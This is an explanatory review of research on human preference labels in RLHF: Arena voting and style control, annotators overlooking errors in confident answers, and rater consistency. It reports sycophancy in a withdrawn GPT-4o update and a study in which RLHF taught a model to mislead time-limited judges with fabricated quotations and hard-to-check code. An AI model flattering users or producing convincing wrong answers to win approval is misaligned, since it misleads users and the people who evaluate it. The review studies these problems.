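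At this point a feature is only a number, so the researchers give a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and have it write a short description of what the feature represents, such as "uses emojis". A second model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if it doesn't match the feature's values well enough.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

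P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for any general tendency to choose the first answer. The researchers report each effect as the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature, with length held constant.

To check their features, Movva and colleagues compared them with the reasons annotators had written for one of the datasets. Annotators mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features in about 60% of the reasons, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

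They also tested how well the features predicted choices. The features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on the Arena data, but only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels. Simple descriptions therefore capture most of what a reward model can learn from Arena votes, at least on the subjective prompts that the researchers kept. The reward model was far from perfect at predicting these votes, so much of the voting remains unexplained.

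### Where voters and annotators differ

Across the datasets, people liked direct, relevant answers and preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. On Arena, Markdown formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset labelled by recruited annotators, writing in prose instead of lists lowered that chance by 48 points. The preference for lists is therefore not limited to people who vote without instructions.

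The groups differ more over tone and refusals:

| Dataset | Who chose | Examples of features and their effect on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Public voters | Refusing the request: −31 points. Cautious, noncommittal framing: −21 |
| Reddit | Forum users, through upvotes | Informal language or slang: +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators | Neutral tone without profanity: +14. Engaging with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
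| PRISM | Annotators | Neutral, formal tone: +9. Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics: −14 |

Because each dataset had its own list of features, Movva and colleagues also had a language model judge 12 general features in 10,000 pairs from each of the five main datasets. Arena and Reddit users often had opposite preferences from the three groups of annotators. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all.

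The comparison can't show that instructions make people more serious, because the annotators, prompts and models all differed. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where jokes are less welcome than in a conversation about films. The instructions for PRISM and Community Alignment asked people to start conversations about values. This guidance on what to discuss has little in common with the detailed rules on layout and accuracy that NVIDIA gave its annotators.

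What the labels can show about people's preferences also depends on how the answers differ. If every answer in a dataset is polite, the labels can't show whether people care about politeness. PRISM drew on 21 models, whose answers differed a lot in style and in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing different values, so more of the differences were about content.

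Community Alignment also records which annotator made each choice, and the preference for lists over prose varied far more between people than any other preference. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred prose, even though the group overall strongly disliked it. Adjusting this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their choices. A developer could therefore give some users paragraphs and others bullet points without also tailoring answers to their politics.

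Arena voters' dislike of refusals affects reward models trained on their votes. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had typically declined a sexual, violent or otherwise harmful request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which had complied. A reward model trained on Arena votes picked the safest of four answers 8.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other abilities. The same change to the votes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Arena score by 112 points. Refusing and complying differ in content more than in presentation, and controlling for length and Markdown would not remove this preference.

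### Two estimates for formatting

Movva and colleagues' figure of 19 points for Markdown seems to contradict LMSYS's finding that formatting had little effect. Both teams studied Arena votes and controlled for length.

The two studies measured formatting differently. LMSYS split it into three overlapping counts and estimated the effect of a moderate difference in each. Movva and colleagues treated Markdown as one feature and compared answers that had more of it with answers that had less. They also used later releases of the data and left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, where layout may matter less.

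A difference that probably matters more is that only LMSYS included the strength of each model. If the best models also use the most Markdown, Movva and colleagues' formula credits Markdown with some of the wins that these models earned by being better, while LMSYS's credits most of those wins to the models. The 19 points are therefore a good guide to what a reward model could learn from the votes, since it isn't given the identity of the model behind each answer either, but they don't reliably show what adding headings to an existing answer would do.

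Movva and colleagues found that answers in Community Alignment that mentioned sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. One answer, for instance, recommended thrift shops to a user who wanted elegant formal outfits. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

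### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Public approval can also become a direct part of the reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried too hard to please users, not only flattering them but also validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

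OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had written earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

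OpenAI's tests before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a written rule wasn't enough to prevent it.

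It is unclear how much of the damage came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The ratings also differ from Arena votes, since a ChatGPT user usually rates one answer without seeing an alternative. Still, the case is a reason not to treat users' immediate approval as a measure of helpfulness. Someone who has just been encouraged to quit their job may well press thumbs-up and only find out later whether the advice was good.

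### Does style control remove real quality?

The main objection to style control, which LMSYS itself raised, is that length and layout are often part of what makes an answer good. An answer to a reasoning question may be longer because it explains each step, which may also make it better. If voters reward the explanation, style control attributes some of that reward to length and removes it from the model's score.

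If model A's answers are one standard deviation longer than model B's, with similar formatting, and A wins 58% of the votes, its advantage is 0.323 in the formula's units. LMSYS's coefficient attributes 0.249 of that to length, leaving 0.074, so A would win only 52% of the time if the answers were equally long. But if half the effect of length comes from useful information, only the other half should be subtracted, and A's fair win rate is 55%. The correct figure depends on how much of the length effect comes from useful information, which the votes can't show.

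Style control can also remove too little. Until LMArena added tone to the formula, any advantage a model gained from its enthusiasm counted as strength. The same is still true of anything the formula leaves out, such as flattery or unjustified confidence. The formula also uses the same coefficients for every prompt within a leaderboard, although extra length may help in a tutorial and spoil a text message. LMSYS's version doesn't count tables, and a list the user asked for counts the same as one nobody needed.

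Both rankings are useful for choosing a model. The ordinary ranking estimates which model voters will prefer as it is, while the controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, which may never happen. A model that has to halve its answers might cut padding or something the user needed.

The objection has more force for RLHF, because a developer who subtracts the estimated effect of style from a reward can't assume that what remains is helpfulness. The subtraction will remove some of the reward for useful explanations and leave some of the reward for charm. Votes also provide little evidence about the trade-off between presentation and accuracy, because LMSYS's formula has no term for correctness and Movva and colleagues left out the questions where correctness was easiest to check. Li and colleagues included errors in their analysis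 of Arena votes, but couldn't tell whether the voters had noticed them.

To separate style from quality, researchers need to show people the same content in different styles, with the styles assigned at random. In 2024 LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials of length and Markdown on its site, Arena. Other researchers have deliberately varied style or inserted errors, though with far fewer judges than Arena has voters.

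## Experiments on how human judges respond to style and errors

People who judge answers quickly often overlook factual errors, and seem to overlook more when an answer sounds confident. More careful judges penalize serious errors much more heavily than bad grammar. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in answers or had someone check the answers for errors.

Three experiments matter most here. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared overall scores with the errors that other people marked, and varied how assertive the answers sounded. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted factual and grammatical errors in answers and shortened some of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approved right and wrong answers under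 a time limit. Their judges had very different chances of catching an error:

| Judges | Background | Time | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, overall scores | Crowd workers, native English speakers | Typically under 1.5 minutes for two answers | No instruction to check facts |
| Hosking and colleagues, error marking | Different crowd workers, same requirements | Typically under 3 minutes for two answers | Instructions to use Google or Wikipedia |
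| Wu and Aji, crowd | 377 crowd workers in the US | At least 20 seconds for two answers | The question and answers side by side |
| Wu and Aji, experts | 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries | About 2 minutes for two answers | Same instructions as the crowd |
| Wen and colleagues, reading questions | 35 experienced readers | 3 minutes for one answer | The passage, about 5,000 tokens long |
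| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 students who knew Python | 10 minutes for one program | Could write tests and run the program |

Hosking and colleagues paid annotators £0.30 per pair for overall scores and £0.60 per pair for marking errors. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than about 83 seconds to score, or 166 seconds to mark for errors.

The three experiments are mainly evidence about tone, length and grammar, because none of them varied headings, bold text or bullet points, which *From Lists to Emojis* examines.

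### What each kind of error costs

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowd workers marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error. Another group imagined they had sent the request themselves and scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

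The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score:

overall score = w₀ − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Each e is 1 if annotators marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points the error subtracts. Hosking and colleagues fitted the weights by lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero if the data give it too little support.

| Error | Share of answers marked, averaged over the five sources | Effect on overall score |
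|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 6.0% | Lower, but much less than for refusal |
| Inconsistent with the request | 5.7% | Lower, but much less than for refusal |
| Off topic or irrelevant | 5.2% | Lower |
| Repetitive | 2.8% | Lower |
| Ignores a requested format or length | 2.6% | Lower |
| Refuses a reasonable request | 1.9% | Largest drop |
| Contradicts itself | 1.6% | None |
| Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% | None |
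| Acts like a person or offers the impossible | 0.7% | None |
| Harmful or offensive | 0.3% | None |

It makes sense that refusal counted most against a response, because a refusal gives the user nothing useful. Grammar was one of four errors with zero weight, but these were also the rarest errors, so there were too few ungrammatical answers to show how much annotators mind them. The formatting result covers only formats and lengths that the user had requested, so it provides little evidence about annotators' taste in layout.

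The low weight for factual errors is the most worrying result. Annotators seem more likely to have missed the errors than to have noticed them and not minded. The people giving overall scores had no instruction to check facts and typically spent less than 83 seconds on two answers. Even the people marking errors agreed less about facts than about refusals (0.64 compared with 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance).

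Hosking and colleagues also found that when an answer fails on one criterion, annotators can judge it more harshly on others. As an attention check, they sometimes replaced an answer with the same model's answer to a different request. Annotators marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although pairing an answer with a different request doesn't make it less accurate. This supports the suspicion that the separate scales in datasets such as HelpSteer2 partly reflect annotators' overall impression of an answer.

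Annotators' overall impressions also depend on what they have just been doing. When people marked errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the scores of people who didn't mark errors. A checklist can therefore change the overall score as well as explain it, which is a reason to expect changes in the guidelines to matter.

### Errors in confident answers

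In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. The instructions were to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; to be authoritative and persuasive; to use very simple language; or to use very complex language. The researchers collected 1,500 answers, had crowd workers mark the errors, and checked a sample of 300 themselves for each kind of error. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the crowd workers and the researchers found each kind of error.

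| Style instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: experts | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: experts | Repetition: crowd | Repetition: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

Experts found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, while crowd annotators found them less than a third as often. The crowd reported factual errors at 57% of the experts' rate in cautious answers, but at only 9% of the experts' rate in assertive ones. A reward model trained on the crowd's judgements would learn that confident answers are more accurate, although the experts found them less accurate.

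Lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, because the crowd also missed repetition in the assertive answers, and noticing repetition takes only careful reading. Annotators may read an answer less critically once it has made a good impression.

Hosking and colleagues served as the experts in their own experiment, so they knew what it was testing. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, with about 60 for each, so an expert rate of 10.5% represents about six answers. The instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of the ordinary answers. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis, but including them made little difference. The gap between crowd and experts is more trustworthy than the differences between styles, because both groups judged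 the same kind of answer.

Complex language had less effect. The crowd found factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%), though the experts found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since people may find a good answer more assertive. Meta's Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, which they saw as an early sign that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models also differed in many other ways.

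*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) supports the finding about tone, using answers to multiple-choice questions. People had less confidence in an answer when its explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure". That is sensible if the model's wording reflects its chance of being right. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

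### Planted errors

Wu and Aji controlled the errors more directly. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and corrected these by hand. Some versions were correct and others contained a specified kind of error, and each type was written at about 100 words and at about 50. Judges saw two versions and chose the better one or declared a tie.

The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess, in which the expected result depends on the difference between two ratings:

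P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two versions, and a tie counts as half a win. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
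| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Wu and Aji conclude in their abstract that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were short or had grammatical errors. This is true of the crowd annotators, for whom a 100-word answer with several major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time and an accurate answer with bad grammar 51% of the time.

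The experts ranked the answers very differently. They would choose the accurate but ungrammatical answer over the one with major errors 78% of the time, and even the correct 50-word answer would beat the one with major errors 69% of the time. Minor errors mattered less to them. A single made-up name or wrong number lowered a 100-word answer's score by only 25 points.

The crowd's ranking is also weak evidence of a preference. Among the 100-word answers, the crowd's favourite would beat its least favourite only 61% of the time. These judges hardly distinguished between false and ungrammatical answers, so the ranking doesn't show that they valued grammar above truth.

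The judges probably didn't read very carefully. One of the answers with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Judges could doubt that advice without looking anything up. Two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, but the website let judges submit after 20. A good record didn't guarantee attention, since Wu and Aji had accepted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%.

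The experts were well educated but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji had chosen these questions because the general public could answer them. The experts judged only 200 pairs, or about 33 per version, so small gaps in their ratings could easily be due to chance. The 216-point gap between bad grammar and major errors is much less likely to be.

The experts still preferred longer answers. They would choose the correct 100-word answer over the correct 50-word one 68% of the time, which may be reasonable, because 100 words can hold twice as much advice. They would also choose a 100-word answer with one minor error over a correct 50-word answer 65% of the time. Whether this is style bias depends on how much the extra advice was worth to the person asking.

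In a second round, judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The experts gave correct 100-word answers a language score of 1109, but those with major factual errors only 1010. The answers with factual errors had no planted language errors, yet they scored slightly below the answers with spelling mistakes (1039). Confident writing can make people think better of the content, and false content can apparently also lower their opinion of the writing.

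### Approval under a time limit

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on judgements that people or simple checks can get wrong. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions and paid evaluators more for judging correctly.

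The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models, one specific to the task and the other trained on Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Setting | Change in approval, percentage points | Mistaken judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
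|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after the model's training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so people had become more willing to accept wrong answers.

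The judges made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before. But a passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words, and most people could read only about a fifth of it in three minutes, so the judges had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. After training, the model's made-up quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves.

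In the programming task, worse presentation helped wrong answers pass. The trained model wrote more tangled programs with fewer separate functions. Judges couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. Before training, the wrong programs were tidier, which made the mistakes easier to find. Good presentation can therefore help a judge reject a wrong answer, and a rubric that rewards readable code may also help judges check whether it is correct.

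The human results are more reliable than the claim about RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to a small fraction of their length during training. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the passage. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it could increase its reward mainly by making its answers sound correct.

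When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the version with the reward from Arena votes and didn't rerun the human part. They also found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but didn't test how much this mattered.

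Wen and colleagues reportedly defended giving the policy limited information as realistic, because human judges can't check everything either. That is true of many labelling jobs, but a developer would normally at least let the policy read the passage it has to answer questions about. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is still good evidence that motivated people with little time approve more wrong answers when the arguments for those answers improve, whatever caused the improvement.

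It also doesn't isolate style. A fabricated quotation is false content, and Wen and colleagues didn't test the same argument in plainer language.

### Would more time, skill or money help?

None of these experiments assigned time or expertise at random. Wu and Aji's experts had more education than the crowd workers and probably spent longer on each pair, so either difference could explain why the experts penalized major errors more. Wen and colleagues gave all judges on a given task the same time limit and list judges' ability as still to be tested.

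*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.099 between the time people spent checking claims and their accuracy. People tend to spend longer on the claims they find hardest, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless. But when people were given retrieved evidence or a model's explanation, their confidence in their wrong answers still averaged above 0.6 out of 1. Annotators who feel that sure have little reason to use extra time.

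Letting annotators look facts up may not help much either. Hosking and colleagues told the annotators marking errors to do this, yet for ordinary answers these annotators reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the experts did. They had under three minutes to check two answers for factual errors and several other kinds of error.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected annotations that an AI had suggested. Bonuses for good work made no meaningful difference. The annotators had a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. The task was quite different from choosing between two answers, but annotators could have a similar incentive if guidelines require an explanation only for low scores. HelpSteer3 avoids this by requiring an explanation for every helpfulness score.

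Much of the crowd's apparent tolerance for false answers probably comes from not noticing the errors. Giving annotators a reference answer may help more than giving them extra time, because those who feel certain can leave the time unused but will find a reference answer harder to ignore. The crowd's preference for longer answers probably has other causes, since Wu and Aji's experts shared it.

### Evidence from 2026

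The answers in these experiments came from models that are now several generations old. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, so judges who missed the old errors are unlikely to catch the new ones. However, more pairs will consist of two correct answers, and in those cases it is reasonable to choose the better-written one.

Newer studies have found similar results, though they don't repeat the planted-error design. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Although the study is recent, GPT-4 is an old model, so the study doesn't test current AI.

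*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared notes on ableist language written by people and by an AI. Participants considered both equally accurate but preferred the AI's overall, citing its consistency, clarity and accessible formatting. Most priority orders would require this preference when the content is equally good, provided that the participants were right about the accuracy.

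People's stated priorities also don't reliably predict how they rate answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people stated how much various qualities mattered to them and then rated models' answers. On average, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100. But length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey hadn't mentioned, were linked to their ratings of the answers at least as strongly as text measures designed to represent the qualities it did mention.

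This could mean that people don't know what drives their ratings, or that the text measures are poor, since a program that counts features of the text can't determine whether an answer is true. When Chen and colleagues replaced those measures with other participants' opinions of each model, people did give higher ratings to models that others associated with the qualities they prioritized. So annotators may sincerely reward answers that seem factual, and length and layout may help create that impression. The data are correlational and can't confirm this.

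Participants' specific requests were more informative than their general priorities. Those who asked for shorter answers in written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings. If a developer wants to know how an annotator feels about long answers, it seems better to ask about length than about helpfulness.

### Would the same person choose the same answer again?

Even a careful preference label is of limited value if the annotator would not choose the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of answers from recent models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5) three days after first judging them. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the pairs. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called their preferred answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

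With only 29 pairs in the "slightly better" group, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The comparison also allowed ties, so some of the changes were probably from a slight preference to none. The researchers chose pairs whose answers differed substantially in content, because one used the person's stored memories and the other didn't. Choices between answers that differ only in layout may well be less stable.

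In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't express a preference at all. People asked for an opinion they don't have will often make one up on the spot, using whatever they notice. In the PRISM data, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected one the person had constructed at the time.

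Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. These annotators rated prompts rather than choosing between two answers, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of presentation or mean that 18.6% of preference labels are wrong.

It also doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The more consistent annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient. But an annotator who gives every dangerous prompt the maximum rating can't be inconsistent, so the filter may partly have selected the strictest annotators. The researchers leave open whether removing the others would produce a better reward model.

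One of their tests, which bears more directly on presentation, compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The test used only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so the percentage could be very different with others, but the results do show that wording affected a judgement that should depend on content.

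Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably judge clear differences in quality consistently. Judgments are likely to be least stable when two answers are close in quality, which is also when presentation is most likely to determine which one people prefer.

Individual inconsistency can still average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. This suggests that random error had little effect on the overall preferences, but the test can't detect a bias that everyone shares. For example, if most people trust confident answers too much, both halves will favour those answers.

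### Annotators under strain

Annotators' moods and working conditions could create a shared bias of this kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to look for it in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They define a "rater state shift" as a lasting, systematic change in annotators' attention, emotions or self-control caused by their working conditions. The shift becomes a problem for training when it changes the labels. For example, people who have spent weeks reading distressing material might start to prefer answers that offer immediate, strong emotional support.

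They express the effect as an average over the annotators' states:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ (share of labels made in state s) × P(A preferred to B in state s)

Suppose calm annotators choose a warm answer over an equally good plain one 50% of the time, and strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If strained annotators produce 40% of the labels, the warm answer is chosen in 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels would give the warm answer an advantage of about 0.32, although calm annotators have no preference. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the advantage.

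Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that people working for the same company, on similar material and under the same pressure, may all shift their judgments in the same direction. Checking whether annotators agree would then not reveal the bias, because they would agree on the biased choice.

The researchers propose a way to test this hypothesis but so far present no data showing that it happens. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot answers, though some workers may do both jobs. Testing the idea directly would require records of what annotators had been reading, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. Public datasets usually omit these records, so the companies that run the labelling are best placed to test it.

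## What happens when the instructions or the task format change

No published study seems to have had people judge the same answers under different rubrics and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Developers often revise their guidelines, switch vendors or change the task, but they usually change several things at once. The closest comparisons suggest that giving annotators better ways to check answers improves the training data more than giving them more written guidance. Length may also have more influence when annotators choose between answers instead of scoring them.

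### OpenAI's change of priorities

OpenAI told the annotators labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed this order for most tasks in the final evaluation. Suppose one answer explains clearly how to prune a rose but names the wrong month, and another is accurate but rambling. Annotators could prefer the clear answer under the training instructions, but should usually prefer the accurate one under the evaluation instructions.

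OpenAI published no set of answers judged under both orders, so readers can't tell how much the order affected annotators' choices. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each. The test prompts came from different organisations, and OpenAI also revised other parts of the instructions during the project.

OpenAI didn't describe the earlier order as a mistake, but it was considering putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training too, at least sometimes, mainly by teaching the model to refuse. It worried that the model would then refuse innocent requests as well, and it thought the right balance depended on the application.

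### Agreement in HelpSteer2

While collecting the HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang and colleagues clarified their guidelines and made quality control stricter. They measured agreement between annotators before and after, using quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing scores at random. If the average squared gap is 1 between two annotators' scores for the same answer and 2 between randomly paired scores, kappa is 0.5. Squaring makes scores of 0 and 4 count as 16 times as great a disagreement as scores of 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues chose a measure that compares two annotators at a time because, with about 1,000 people on the project, larger groups rarely rated the same answers.

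| Scale | Kappa at first | After the improvements | After final filtering | Standard deviation of scores | Implied squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

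The clarifications covered questions such as whether coherence ratings should take earlier messages into account and how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. But Wang and colleagues also used up to five annotators per answer and kept only the three who agreed most. The vendor had at least two people review every annotation and removed the work of annotators it didn't trust. These checks and the final filtering removed about half of all annotations.

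Some of these steps raise kappa even if nobody judges differently. If five annotators give an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, keeping only 3, 3 and 4 turns a split into near agreement. The published figures don't separate this effect from that of clearer instructions. There is weak evidence that the instructions helped. The question about earlier messages concerned coherence directly, and kappa for coherence rose by 0.218, nearly as much as for helpfulness (0.241) and much more than for complexity (0.123).

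Clearer definitions can also resolve disagreements that collecting more labels can't. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could rate the same response the same way every time, so comparing annotators' ratings with their own earlier ones would not reveal that their definitions differ.

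Agreement, as measured by kappa, stayed lower on coherence, complexity and verbosity, but kappa can be low even when annotators' scores are close, if the scores vary little. Annotators were about as close on coherence as on helpfulness, and kappa was lower mainly because coherence scores varied so little. If annotators use a scale in the same way, the squared gap expected by chance is twice the variance of the scores. That is 3.23 for helpfulness but only 0.84 for coherence, because most answers were coherent. Multiplying these figures by 1 − κ gives the implied gaps in the table, which are 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.48 for coherence. The standard deviations may describe averages of several annotators' scores, which vary less than individual scores, and allowing for that makes the two gaps about equal.

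The filtering also favoured agreement on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues brought in extra annotators when helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, and finally dropped pairs where the gap remained. Disagreements about an answer's layout would not have triggered either step if the helpfulness scores were similar. Dropping those pairs raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but only 0.012 for verbosity.

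### Code instructions and vendors in HelpSteer3

In HelpSteer3, words about length appear in 38.0% of the reasons code annotators gave for their choices, compared with 31.3% in the general set. Wang and colleagues had told code annotators to check for enough comments and an established coding style. Comments make a program longer, so the instruction may have drawn attention to length. But other differences could also explain the gap. Code annotators had different requests, a background in software and longer answers (2,101 characters on average, against 1,734), and they wrote slightly longer reasons.

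If the instruction had a strong effect, words about coherence and format should also be unusually common in the code reasons, since they are closer to coding style. They appear in 54.0% of those reasons, compared with 50.0% in the general set and 56.5% in science, where annotators had no such instruction.

Annotators from HelpSteer3's two vendors expressed preferences of different strengths. Scale AI's annotators most often called one answer "better", while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual set, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to take a firmer view, and that the multilingual prompts were easier and led to more similar answers. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, while the general and science prompts came from the newer WildChat collection.

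| Labels | Vendor | Main source of prompts | Distribution of preferences | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | Two peaks, near −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
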